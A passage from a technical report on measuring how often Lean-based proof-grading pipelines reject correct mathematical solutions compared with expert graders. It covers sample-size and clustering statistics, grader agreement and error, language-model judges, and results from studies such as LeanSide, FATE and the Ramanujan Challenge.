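expert-accepted solutions. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, n is 246. If experts accept 43% of what they read, as in the Open Proof Corpus, that means grading about 570 solutions. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

This formula assumes that solutions are independent, but solutions to the same problem are not, because a missing definition or a consistently mistranslated condition will cause all of them to be rejected. The within-problem correlation ρ is 0 if the verdict on one correct solution does not help predict the verdict on another, and 1 if all correct solutions to a problem receive the same verdict. With m correct solutions per problem, the required number of solutions is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For eight solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.5,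 the design effect is 4.5, and the team needs about 1,100 expert-accepted solutions from nearly 140 problems. With two per problem and the same correlation, it needs 369 solutions from 185 problems. When grading is the main expense, it is better to add problems than to add solutions to the same ones.

The correlation is likely to be especially high for final-answer pipelines, because the correct solutions to a problem all lead to much the same Lean theorem, so their verdicts should differ mainly by chance. If ρ is close to 1, eight solutions to the same problem provide barely more information than one.

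*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on real language-model tests, standard errors that account for grouped questions can be more than three times as large as ones that ignore the grouping. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of 9. The paper recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which here are the problems and the solutions.

To compute the interval, a team can divide n by the design effect and use the result in the Wilson formula. Anglin's simulations show that the multiplier of 1.96 also needs adjusting, because a small number of groups gives an imprecise estimate of the variation between them. With 30 problems, for example, the usual replacement is about 2.05. Another option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on thousands of artificial samples. Each sample should draw whole problems at random, not single solutions.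 Anglin found that also resampling the items within each group improves accuracy when groups are moderately sized, but makes the interval too wide when each group has only a few items.

### Repeated runs and comparisons between pipelines

Most provers and autoformalizers involve chance, so the same pipeline can reject a solution on one run and accept it on another. Grayzel ran the cheap judges four times on the same 200 solutions, and one model's agreement with the human grades ranged from 83% to 87.5%. The highest figure came from the original run, the only one Grayzel would have reported without the repeats. A team measuring a Lean pipeline should run it several times on every solution and report the average.

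Repeated runs also distinguish chance failures from permanent ones. Suppose a pipeline rejects 25% of correct solutions in a single run. If half of the correct solutions always pass and the other half pass with probability one-half, only about 3% will fail four runs in a row. If instead a quarter can never pass because a definition is missing, 25% will fail all four. A user who accepts a solution when any of four runs succeeds would get very different results from these two pipelines, so the published rate should be based on the number of runs used in practice. Accepting any success also gives wrong solutions four chances to pass, so the team has to remeasure the false-positive rate under that rule. Four runs on 246 solutions still give a sample of only 246 solutions.

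When a team compares two pipelines, both should grade the same solutions. For example, pipelines A and B might both grade the same 246 expert-accepted solutions, one per problem.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A accepts | 186 | 10 | 196 |
| A rejects | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 211 | 35 | 246 |

A's false-negative rate is 20% and B's is 14%. If these figures came from two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would include zero. But both pipelines graded the same solutions, so we can use McNemar's test, which depends only on the 35 solutions on which they differ and not on the 211 on which they agree. If the pipelines were equally good, each of the 35 would be as likely to favor A as B. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then occur about 1.7% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence that B rejects fewer correct solutions.

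The test also saves expert time, because experts need to grade only the solutions on which the verdicts differ to find out which pipeline has the lower false-negative rate. To express the difference in percentage points, they must also grade a sample of the other solutions to estimate the total number of correct ones.

McNemar's test assumes that the solutions graded differently by the two methods are independent. If most of the 25 came from two or three problems, the evidence would be much weaker, and the team should resample whole problems instead. When Grayzel did this, the intervals widened. Every finding that a cheap judge was no worse than an expensive one still held, but two findings that they were equivalent no longer did.

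### Expert-graded collections

A team can skip most of the grading by running its pipeline on solutions that experts have already marked. Since every solution has a grade, the team doesn't need to reweight the results, and the main cost is computing. Three collections are the most useful.

| Collection | Graded solutions | Problems | Marks | Main gap |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 | 1,010 | Correct or incorrect | Mostly high-school level |
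| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | 30 | 0 to 7 | Few problems |
| IMProofBench | 39 to 61 each for three of the models | 77 | 0 to 3 | Private, with missing grades |

The Open Proof Corpus is the best starting point. It contains proofs from six language models, and experts judged 43% of them correct, which gives more than 2,000 chances to observe a false rejection. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level. Parts of the corpus are not random samples. One part contains only solutions with correct final answers. In another, experts graded all eight proofs for 60 problems, but for the rest they graded only the proofs picked by a selection method. A team should leave the proofs picked by that method out of its main estimate. It can use the 60 complete sets to estimate the within-problem correlation before planning a larger study.

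The corpus also includes 114 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems that already have formal statements. These problems suit the conditional rate because they are known to be formalizable. A team can also run the prover twice, starting once from the existing formal statement and once from the English text, and compare the results to see how many rejections come from translation.

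IMO-GradingBench has a finer scale. Luong and colleagues built it from human-graded solutions by Google's internal models, sorted the marks into four categories, and chose solutions so that the categories were roughly equal in size. The share of rejections that are wrong will therefore not carry over to ordinary use, where the mix of good and bad solutions is different. The "almost correct" category covers marks from 4 to 6, so a team that wants a cut-off of 6 needs the original marks. Grayzel counted 341 passes at that cut-off, or about 11 per problem. With a within-problem correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent solutions, and the margin around a rate of 20% would be nearly 11 percentage points. For a final-answer pipeline, the collection may provide little more information than 30 independent solutions, one for each problem.

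ProofBench, which Grayzel used to check the results, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Only 94 proofs score 6 or more, and 122 score from 2 to 5, so the choice of cut-off matters more there than in a typical olympiad.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) covers research-level mathematics, where the end-to-end and conditional rates are likely to differ most. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a full solution) without knowing which model produced them, so 3 is the natural cut-off. The problems are private, so an outside team would need the organizers' help to run a pipeline on them. Grades are also sparse, with 39 for GPT-5.4, 48 for GPT-5.2 and 61 for GPT-5. *IMProofBench* fills the gaps with estimates from a statistical model, which is reasonable for ranking language models, but this comparison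 needs actual expert grades. If one model had 20 full solutions and a pipeline rejected 4 of them, the Wilson interval for the rejection rate would be 8% to 42%.

All of these collections consist of proofs written by language models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a pipeline would reject correct work by students. Developers may also have trained an autoformalizer or prover on the problems in the public collections, and a pipeline may reject fewer correct solutions to those problems than to new ones. A team that relies on a public collection should add a smaller set of new problems, have its own experts grade the solutions, and compare the rejection rates for the two sets.

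## Whether the expert grade is the right standard

Expert graders sometimes overlook errors in long proofs, so a pipeline is sometimes right to reject a solution they accepted. A false-negative rate measured against expert grades therefore includes the experts' mistakes as well as the pipeline's, and the experts' share grows as the pipeline improves.

### How far graders agree

The most useful evidence comes from proofs that two people graded independently. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the two judges agreed on 90.4% of these proofs. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and p is about 5%. This estimate is probably low, because a well-hidden error can get past both judges, who then agree on the wrong grade. Judges flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain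 but disagreed on nearly 10% of the double-graded ones, so many of the mistakes must have come from judges who felt sure. Discarding the flagged proofs would not remove those mistakes.

Raw agreement can mislead when most solutions get the same grade. Two graders who each fail 95% of solutions at random will agree about 90% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

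κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the graders handed out the same proportions of grades at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If judges passed 43% of the double-graded proofs, as they did in the Open Proof Corpus as a whole, pₑ is 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51 and kappa is about 0.80.

University-level work gives similar figures. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had qualified mathematicians grade 600 model-written answers to textbook exercises. A second grader marked 180 of them and agreed with the first on 89.4% (kappa 0.77). When both rejected an answer, though, they picked the same first wrong step only 53% of the time.

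Experts disagree more often on finer scales. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six American olympiad problems, planted errors in them, and had two experts mark the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa of 0.76 penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of their size, so it isn't comparable with the 0.77 above.

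Expert graders agree least on research mathematics. Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade answers to 18 IMProofBench questions, which produced 144 pairs of grades on a scale from 0 to 3. The two grades matched in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance would have produced about 27% agreement. With only 18 questions, these figures are imprecise. They may also understate how reliable the benchmark's usual graders are, since those graders wrote the questions. Some of the second graders marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a result it cited exists.

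The same graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Expert grades are therefore a more reliable standard for pipelines that check only the final answer than for those that check the proof.

### What expert mistakes do to the measured rate

Suppose that a share e of the solutions experts accept is in fact wrong. Let F be the true false-negative rate and w the chance that the pipeline rejects a wrong solution. The pipeline then rejects a share F of the correct solutions and a share w of the wrong ones, and the team counts both as false rejections:

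measured rate = (1 − e)F + e·w.

If the pipeline rejects 5% of correct solutions and all wrong ones, and 8% of the solutions experts accept are wrong (e = 8%), the measured rate of false rejection is 0.92 × 5% + 8% = 12.6%. Out of 100 solutions that experts accept, the pipeline wrongly rejects between four and five and rightly rejects eight, so nearly two-thirds of its apparent mistakes are actually expert errors.

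The distortion is e(w − F), so it matters most for good pipelines. If the true rate were 33%, the same expert mistakes would raise the measured rate only to 38%. A perfect pipeline would still have a measured rate of 8%, and improving its translation or proof search could not lower it.

The Open Proof Corpus gives a rough idea of e. If judges are equally likely to pass a bad proof and fail a good one, an error rate of 5% means that about 7% of the proofs they pass are wrong. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose this way, each judge misses about 8% of flawed proofs, and about 12% of the proofs that a single judge passes are wrong. The example's value of 8% for e is therefore realistic for work graded once, but the range from 7% to 12% leaves the true rate very uncertain. If the pipeline rejects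 every wrong solution, a measured rate of 12.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 6% when e is 7%, and of less than 1% when e is 12%.

Experts can also reject correct solutions, as the second graders for IMProofBench did. The false-negative rate leaves these solutions out because it covers only those that experts accepted. If Lean-based grading rejects them more often than it rejects the accepted ones, the measured rate will be too low. This could easily happen when a solution relies on an obscure theorem that the grader doesn't know and Mathlib doesn't include.

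### How much detail a proof needs

Sometimes the expert and the pipeline disagree although neither has made a mistake. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a written proof justifies a claim in enough detail is partly subjective. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus were instructed to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A passing proof may skip an easy step, miss an easily settled edge case, or contain a small, easily fixed calculation error. A proof fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't obvious, leaves out heavy algebra, or cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online. Theorems with a Wikipedia article are acceptable.

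In a proof-level pipeline, the prover may be able to supply a skipped step because the step is still true, but a missed edge case can make the written step false. Suppose a proof goes from ax = ay to x = y without mentioning that a might be 0. An expert who sees that the case a = 0 is easy may take off one point and pass the proof. But a faithful Lean version of the step can't be proved, because the step fails when a = 0.

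When a solution uses "clearly" in place of an argument, an autoformalizer has nothing to translate. A powerful prover may fill the gap without flagging it, even if the missing argument is the hardest part of the problem, while a weaker one may fail to prove a step that any teacher would allow. Improving the prover can therefore reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

Marking rubrics can also require a step that is not logically necessary. In the LCM problem, a rubric might reserve a point for checking that 120 and 248 have a GCD of 8 and an LCM of 3720. If the problem guarantees that an answer exists, a student who derives 248 and stops has answered the question, but could still lose the point and fail.

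A team can separate these cases with a fixed set of labels.

| What the solution contains | Expert | Pipeline | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious error that the expert overlooked | Accepts | Rejects | Expert error: correct the grade |
| A standard fact or short step left to the reader | Accepts | Rejects | False rejection |
| A minor but real error that the marking rules forgive | Accepts | Rejects | Difference in standards |
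| A serious gap that the prover fills | Rejects | Accepts | False acceptance |
| A sound argument without a step that only the rubric requires | Rejects | Accepts | Difference in standards |
| A harmless gap that the prover fills | Accepts | Accepts | Agreement, with the repair noted |

When Lean rejects a solution over an error that the experts forgave, the rejection counts as false if the aim is to reproduce the experts' marks, but not if the aim is to test logical correctness. The team can publish a rate for each aim. For the second rate, it has to remove every solution that the experts accepted despite an error, including those that the pipeline also accepted. Graders therefore need to record minor errors the first time they read a solution, before anyone knows which solutions Lean rejected.

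### Second graders and re-grading

Adding a second grader is the most direct remedy. If each grader independently misses 8% of flawed proofs, requiring both to pass a proof cuts the share of accepted solutions that are wrong from about 12% to about 1%. The real improvement will be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Requiring two passes also rejects more correct solutions, so a third expert should settle disagreements. Fang and colleagues use a third expert for disagreements and for answers that a grader found impossible to judge or graded with low confidence.

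*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which introduced the ProofBench collection, had two experts grade more than 40% of solutions and resolve differences in partial credit by discussion. Discussion helps when the marking rules are unclear. The team should save the original grades first, because no one can tell from a consensus how often a single grader errs.

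Re-grading only the solutions on which the expert and the pipeline disagree saves work, but it biases the comparison in the pipeline's favor. Every changed grade turns a disagreement into an agreement, and no agreement can become a disagreement, so even a careless re-grader who changes grades at random will make the pipeline look better.

Grayzel's results show how large the effect could be, although they concern language-model judges, not Lean. On the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, the strictest panel, which passed a proof only if all three cheap judges did, failed 76 of the 341 that human graders had passed, a false-negative rate of 22%. It also passed 45 solutions that the humans had failed. Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 of the 121 disagreements without seeing the earlier grades. Its grades matched the panel's on 8 of the 15 solutions that only the humans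 had passed, and on 10 of the 25 that only the panel had passed.

Grayzel treats these results as indicative and does not change the human grades. Using the results to correct all 121 disagreements in the same proportions would remove about 41 of the panel's 76 false rejections, turn about 18 solutions into joint passes, and lower the false-negative rate to 11%. But nobody re-graded the 879 agreements. If GPT-5.5 had reversed the human grade on just 5% of those, about 31 joint failures would become new false rejections and about 13 joint passes would become failures. The rate would then be 20%, close to the original rate.

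A fair procedure for a Lean pipeline needs a few rules:

- Re-grade the disagreements together with random samples of the joint passes and joint failures, in one shuffled pile. The re-grader should not know the first grade, the verdict or the reason for selection.
- Weight each re-graded solution by the number it represents.
- Change a grade only when the re-grader can point to a specific error, or explain why the first grader's objection fails. Send conflicts to a third expert.
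- Publish the rate before and after re-grading.

Solutions that both the expert and the pipeline rejected deserve particular attention, because any correct solutions that both missed can be found only among them. Fang and colleagues sampled rejected answers to check an automatic grader that reviews each answer eight times. Human graders accepted 2.8% of the answers in which all eight reviews had found an error.

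### When Lean finds a counterexample

A counterexample can change an expert's grade, but a failed proof search should not. If an expert misses the error in factoring x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², Lean can refute the identity at x = 0, where the cubic equals 1 and the product equals −1. The expert can confirm this by hand in seconds, without trusting the translation into Lean.

A counterexample in Lean is decisive only if it also refutes the sentence that the solver wrote, read in context, because the Lean statement may be a mistranslation. For example, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, but not the theorem itself, which concerns positive whole numbers.

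A counterexample proves only that a step is false. The solution may still deserve to pass, because the step may contain a typing error or the rest of the proof may not depend on it. Many serious flaws have no counterexample, because the step is true but the solver hasn't justified it. So counterexamples can correct some grades, but they can't replace a second grader.

### Language models as graders

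Language models would make this grading much cheaper. In 2026, Grayzel tested models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with reference solutions supplied. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decisions 85.5% of the time (κ = 0.68), and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84% of the time (κ = 0.65). The most accurate judge on that sample, the openly available GPT-OSS-120B, reached 87.5% (κ = 0.72). Failing every proof would have matched the human decisions 71.5% of the time (κ = 0). Grayzel graded the full set of 1,000 proofs only with the cheap models, and the strictest panel of these reached 87.9% (κ = 0.73).

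That is not far below the agreement between two humans in other collections. On part of the Open Proof Corpus, a majority vote of five GPT-5 gradings matched the human label 90.8% of the time, slightly more often than two human judges matched each other. Models did less well in other tests. Ospanov and colleagues found that their experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.76, while models using standard methods stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. On research-level proofs, a single run of the verifier in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) found 66% of the errors that mathematicians had identified.

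Even 88% agreement is too low for measuring a small false-negative rate. Human graders had failed 14.5% of the proofs that Grayzel's strictest panel passed. If a team used that panel in place of experts, e would be 14.5%, taking the human grades as the truth. A pipeline that rejected every wrong solution and 5% of correct ones would then appear to reject 19% of correct ones. If the panel decided by majority vote instead of unanimously, e would be 25.6% and the pipeline would appear to reject 29%. Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 proofs the panel wrongly passed had a human mark of 4 or 5. Such solutions are nearly right, but a proof-level pipeline should still reject them.

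Stricter reviewing reduces these wrongful passes but also rejects correct solutions. Fang and colleagues' automatic grader rejects an answer if any of its eight reviews finds a serious error. Human graders rejected only 8.7% of the answers it passed, but the paper's figures imply that it failed about 21% of the answers that humans accepted. A team using it as the standard would therefore lose about a fifth of the correct solutions, perhaps the most unusual ones. Luong and colleagues noticed that their own automatic grader sometimes punished correct but unconventional solutions too harshly.

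Changing the grading model can also change the standard. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs an average of 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on a seven-point scale. Agreement between models does not prove that they are right, either. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system whose internal verifier and separate jury of models agreed closely during the 2026 olympiad. The paper attributes one error to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". A Lean pipeline that uses a language model to judge faithfulness may have the same blind spot as a language-model grader.

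Experts therefore still have to set the standard, but models can help a team decide where a second expert would be most useful. In Fang and colleagues' study, human graders accepted 91% of the answers that passed all eight reviews and 68% of those that passed seven. A team could send most of the answers that passed seven reviews to another expert, and only a small random sample of the rest, as long as it weights the results to account for the different sampling rates.

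## What direct comparisons with experts have found

As of December 2026, only one published study appears to give a false-negative rate for whole proofs graded by experts and by a Lean pipeline. Guo and colleagues found that LeanSide, their feedback tool for undergraduates, rejected 15 (27%) of the 56 student proofs that experts judged fully correct. Other studies pair expert grades with Lean verdicts, but they score single rubric items or check Lean code that the solver wrote. Nobody seems to have measured the rate on olympiad or Putnam solutions.

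### Student proofs in linear algebra

LeanSide was used in an advanced linear algebra course at Berkeley, with 14 questions released over 13 weeks. In two-hour sessions, 23 students wrote proofs, submitted them, read the feedback and revised. They could consult notes and search the web but not use AI tools. Of the 137 proofs they submitted, the experts judged 56 fully correct, found at least one wrong step in 57, and judged the other 24 incomplete but free of errors.

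LeanSide first tries to prove each step in Lean. If every step passes, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem. It marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a combined rate of 27% (95% Wilson interval 17% to 40%). Guo and colleagues report that it accepted very few flawed or unfinished proofs, so it must have rejected nearly all 81 of them. About 16% of its rejections (15 of roughly 96) were therefore mistaken.

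LeanSide may have given some of its four "incomplete" verdicts even though the Lean proof succeeded. The tool stores prepared results called rubric lemmas, each matching an item in the course's marking rubric. If the combined proof uses more than two of them, LeanSide marks the student's proof incomplete, even if Lean accepts the combined proof. This rule stops the prover from supplying an argument that the student left out, but it could also cause a correct proof to be marked incomplete.

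Guo and colleagues trace the wrongly rejected steps to two main causes. Sometimes the prover could not prove a valid claim, either because the student had taken an unusual route or because the claim was irrelevant to any solution the designers had planned for. In other cases the student left out something a human reader would assume. For example, a student using the singular value decomposition might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices or giving their dimensions, and LeanSide might then treat them as real numbers. Guo and colleagues count these cases as wrong verdicts on faithful translations but acknowledge that they could equally be called mistranslations. They do not report how many rejections each cause accounts for.

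### From steps to whole proofs

The step-level results look much better. The experts judged 1,038 steps correct and found faithful translations for 1,020 of them. LeanSide refused 40 of those 1,020, or 3.9%. It has to accept every step, though, and the average submission had about 8.5 of them. If steps fail independently, the chance that a correct proof loses at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.039)^8.5 ≈ 0.29.

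The predicted 29% is close to the 27% that LeanSide rejected, but the match is partly luck. The calculation covers only refused steps, so it should be compared with the 11 of the 56 proofs (20%) marked as containing an error. With so few proofs, the difference between 29% and 20% could be chance. It could also mean that refusals cluster in the same proofs. If a student never says that U is a matrix, for example, every later step that mentions U may fail, and several refused steps then lead to only one rejected proof. If refusals always came in pairs, the same calculation would predict about 15%.

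An earlier system from the same Berkeley group shows a similar pattern. In 2025, *LeanTutor* tested a small OpenAI model from 2024 on 150 correct proofs in basic arithmetic, providing a reference solution for each. When the model translated one step at a time, it got 57% of the steps right but only 18% of the whole proofs. When it translated each proof in one go, it got 52% of the steps and 27% of the whole proofs right, perhaps because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer proofs. These figures measure translation quality rather than final grades, and the model was weak even for its time.

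If LeanSide refused correct steps independently at its observed rate, a correct twenty-step proof would fail 55% of the time. To fail only 5% of correct 8.5-step proofs, a pipeline could refuse only about 0.6% of correct steps, less than a sixth of LeanSide's rate.

The share of error messages that are wrong may be more useful to a student. LeanSide refused almost all of the 95 incorrect steps with faithful translations. It also refused 40 correct steps, so about 30% of its roughly 135 refusals were mistaken. Students agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate verdicts, usually because they could check the disputed step themselves. One student explained that it is much easier to be sure of a single step than of a whole proof.

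### How far the 27% carries

LeanSide had course-specific help that a general-purpose grader would lack. Guo and colleagues used fast language models to keep response times short, and made up for the models' weaker reasoning with a library of small lemmas written for the course. They had stronger models prove the rubric lemmas, and tuned the pipeline by trying the library on full-credit proofs from the course's past exams and adding lemmas wherever the prover failed. Without the library, the same models would surely have rejected more solutions. The researchers also chose linear algebra and optimization partly because their translation and proof modules were more reliable in those subjects.

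The choice of models has the opposite effect. LeanSide had to answer students within a session and on a classroom budget, and Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce false rejections. A pipeline that can spend an hour on each proof might do much better than 27% on the same submissions. So the rate for other pipelines could be higher or lower.

The sample is smaller than it looks because students sometimes submitted several proofs for the same question. The paper describes the 137 proofs as covering 50 problems, but the course had only 14 questions, so 50 must be the number of student-question pairs. Of the 56 correct proofs, at least six must therefore be a student's second or later correct proof for the same question. Some of these probably followed a false rejection, because the researchers recorded 11 revisions in which a student resubmitted the same proof or only added detail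 to help the prover.

If exactly six were repeats, counting only the first correct proof from each pair would give a rate between 18% (if LeanSide rejected all six repeats) and 30% (if it accepted them all). Resubmission raises the rate if a proof that failed once is more likely than others to fail again, as when a lemma is missing, but doesn't bias it if every run has the same independent chance of failure. LeanSide had both kinds of failure. One student resubmitted an identical unfinished proof and got a useful hint instead of a baffling error message, so chance played some part.

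Proofs of the same question also tend to be accepted or rejected together. If the 56 correct proofs were spread evenly over the 14 questions, with a within-question correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 22 independent proofs, and the interval would widen to roughly 13% to 47%. The students picked the questions, and the researchers encouraged them to choose ones they felt unsure about, so their proofs may have been more roundabout than those in ordinary homework.

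The expert standard was the course rubric, applied by two researchers who had taken or audited the course. Both independently judged the sessions of six students, and the instructor settled their disagreements. They marked a step wrong if it did not meet the rubric's level of detail, even when it was mathematically valid. Some sound proofs may therefore be missing from the 56, and the 27% does not measure how LeanSide treated any such proofs. The judges had to review the generated Lean code along with the proofs to decide whether the translations were faithful, so they were not blind to how the tool had translated each step.

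### Marking by rubric item

*Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, which Mehta, Lu and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares Lean with human graders on partial credit. They tested a later version of LeanTutor on 50 student submissions to one problem, which human graders had marked on a seven-item rubric. The system gave credit for a rubric item when Lean verified the corresponding claim, and its marks matched the human ones 57.1% of the time.

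The team then added a check for large jumps, and agreement rose to 62.1%. If the Lean proof of a single claim covers two or more rubric items, the student has probably skipped something, so the system withholds credit for the jump.

Some disagreements were under-credits, where the system withheld a mark that the human gave. These are the closest thing here to false rejections. The rest were over-credits, where the system gave a mark that the human withheld. Mehta and colleagues chart both for every rubric item but don't give overall shares. With the jump check in place, the system and the human disagreed on 37.9% of marks, and some of those disagreements were over-credits, so under-credits made up less than 37.9% of all marks. The check can only remove credit, so it cannot have reduced under-crediting, and the five-point gain came entirely from fewer over-credits.

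Even an exact share would not be a false-negative rate, because it would be a share of all items, not just those the humans credited. The study also used only one problem, so it is unclear whether the results reflect how the system generally behaves or are particular to that problem.

The team also measured how much of a student's proof the Lean translation kept, using 100 homework proofs from ten problems in the same course. A language model could match 72% of what the students had written to a lemma in the Lean version. The unmatched 28% may include remarks that the proofs didn't need, but students cannot get credit for any claim missing from the Lean version.

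### Models that write their own Lean

In graduate algebra, the gap between expert and Lean grading results was very large, at least for the models of 2025. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on two sets of 100 problems. FATE-H is at the level of honors courses and graduate study, and FATE-X is at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Lean specialists wrote the formal statement of every problem. The models usually worked out an informal proof before writing a Lean proof. Algebraists with doctoral training graded only the informal proof, while Lean checked the code.

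| Model (all from 2025) | FATE-H: informal proof correct, 1 attempt | FATE-H: Lean accepts, 1 attempt | FATE-H: Lean accepts, 64 attempts | FATE-X: informal proof correct, 1 attempt | FATE-X: Lean accepts, 64 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 0.4% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 0.5% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

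DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, and the other three models specialize in Lean. DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were about as reliable as the work of PhD students and postdocs, who solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they tried in a timed test.

The paper's main comparison is between one informal attempt and 64 Lean attempts, which understates the gap. With one attempt at each, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave a correct informal proof for 39% of FATE-H problems and a valid Lean proof for 0.4%. The model also started afresh on each of the 64 Lean attempts and could choose a different proof, so these were not repeated tries at formalizing a single graded argument.

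The mismatch doesn't matter for DeepSeek-R1, because none of its Lean proofs passed in any attempt. Lean therefore verified none of the 71 FATE-H arguments that experts accepted. If the model is treated as a pipeline that formalizes its own solutions, its false-negative rate in this sample was 100%, with a Wilson lower bound of 95%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got a Lean proof for only three FATE-H problems in 64 attempts, so at least 36 of the 39 problems for which it had a correct informal proof (92%) ended without a valid Lean proof.

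A practical grading system would be set up differently. The models wrote each Lean proof in a single pass, without seeing error messages, running partial proofs or searching the library. But they didn't have to translate the problems into Lean, a step where a real pipeline can also fail. Solving each problem and writing the Lean proof at the same time also hurt their mathematics. When Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for informal proofs alone, without showing it the Lean statements, its accuracy on FATE-X rose from 33% to 43%.

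Lean specialists then looked for errors in the code that followed correct informal proofs on FATE-H.

| Error in the Lean code | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (39 proofs) | DeepSeek-R1 (71 proofs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invented or misused a Mathlib result | 35 | 70 |
| Misunderstood Lean's rules or tactics | 36 | 70 |
| Changed the opening lines of the file | Not counted | 63 |
| Other lapses, such as unfinished proofs or unmatched brackets | 19 | 18 |
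| Departed from the informal argument | 3 | 0 |

Most proofs contained several kinds of error, so it is unclear from the counts which errors alone would have made a proof fail. Some would be easy to prevent. For example, a pipeline can supply the opening lines of the file, and a search tool can check whether a Mathlib theorem exists. The last row of the table matters most for grading because it shows that the Lean code nearly always attempted the argument the experts had approved. The failures therefore came mostly from errors in writing Lean rather than from changes to the mathematical approach.

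### Research problems with two separate verdicts

The Ramanujan Challenge involved newer models and harder mathematics. It had eight research-level questions with unpublished proofs and two open conjectures, all about formulas for constants such as π. Participants, most of whom used AI, submitted solutions in July and August 2026. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) analyzes 137 submissions to the eight questions. Every submission had a written proof, and 120 also had supporting code in Lean or general mathematical software.

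Human reviewers graded the written proofs and the code separately. They judged 54 of the proofs correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. For the code, they judged 25 submissions fully correct, 65 partly correct and 30 seriously flawed. All 25 submissions with fully correct code used Lean. A Lean specialist graded the Lean code by checking that it compiled, contained no unproved shortcuts, and used definitions that matched the problem.

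At least 29 of the 54 correct written proofs lacked fully correct code, but this doesn't mean that Lean rejected them. Many participants wrote no Lean, and others formalized only part of their argument. The fairest group to examine is the submissions whose Lean code contained no placeholders or added axioms. Reviewers judged the code correct in 58% of these and the written proof correct in 49%. All 25 correct pieces of code belong to this group, so the percentages imply that it contains 43 submissions, 21 of them with a correct written proof.

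Those totals still don't determine the false-negative rate, because Sorani and colleagues do not report how many submissions in this group received each combination of verdicts. The rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all 21 correct written proofs came with correct code, to 86%, if 18 of them came with the 18 faulty pieces of code. The totals do show that at least four submissions had a complete formal proof but a written one that reviewers did not fully accept, since 25 had correct code and only 21 had correct written proofs.

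By contrast, when Lean code contained a placeholder or an added axiom, reviewers accepted only 11% of the accompanying written proofs, so an unfinished formalization was often a sign of a flawed proof. However, participants chose what to formalize, and someone with a shaky argument is likely to get stuck in Lean. An independent pipeline's failure to formalize somebody else's proof would be weaker evidence of a flaw.

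The human grades are also less certain than they would be in a study designed around human grading. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission, and the reviewers used an AI assistant and AI summaries of possible problems.

The study also had three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade the same written proofs. Taken together, they failed to give full marks to 28% of the proofs that humans considered correct. When they also received structured summaries of the proof and code, the figure rose to 36%, although they wrongly passed fewer proofs. LeanSide's 27% comes from much easier mathematics and a different grading scale, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. They do show that grading without Lean can also reject a large share of correct work.

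### Olympiad and Putnam solutions

No published study appears to have run a Lean pipeline on a set of expert-graded olympiad or Putnam solutions and reported a false-negative rate. Luong and colleagues have published a large graded collection, but their automatic grader is a language model. Dekoninck and colleagues have also published one, but they compare how well models write informal and formal proofs. Leang and colleagues report Magenta's success on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they count a problem as solved only when Lean accepts a proof, so their result can't reveal a false rejection.

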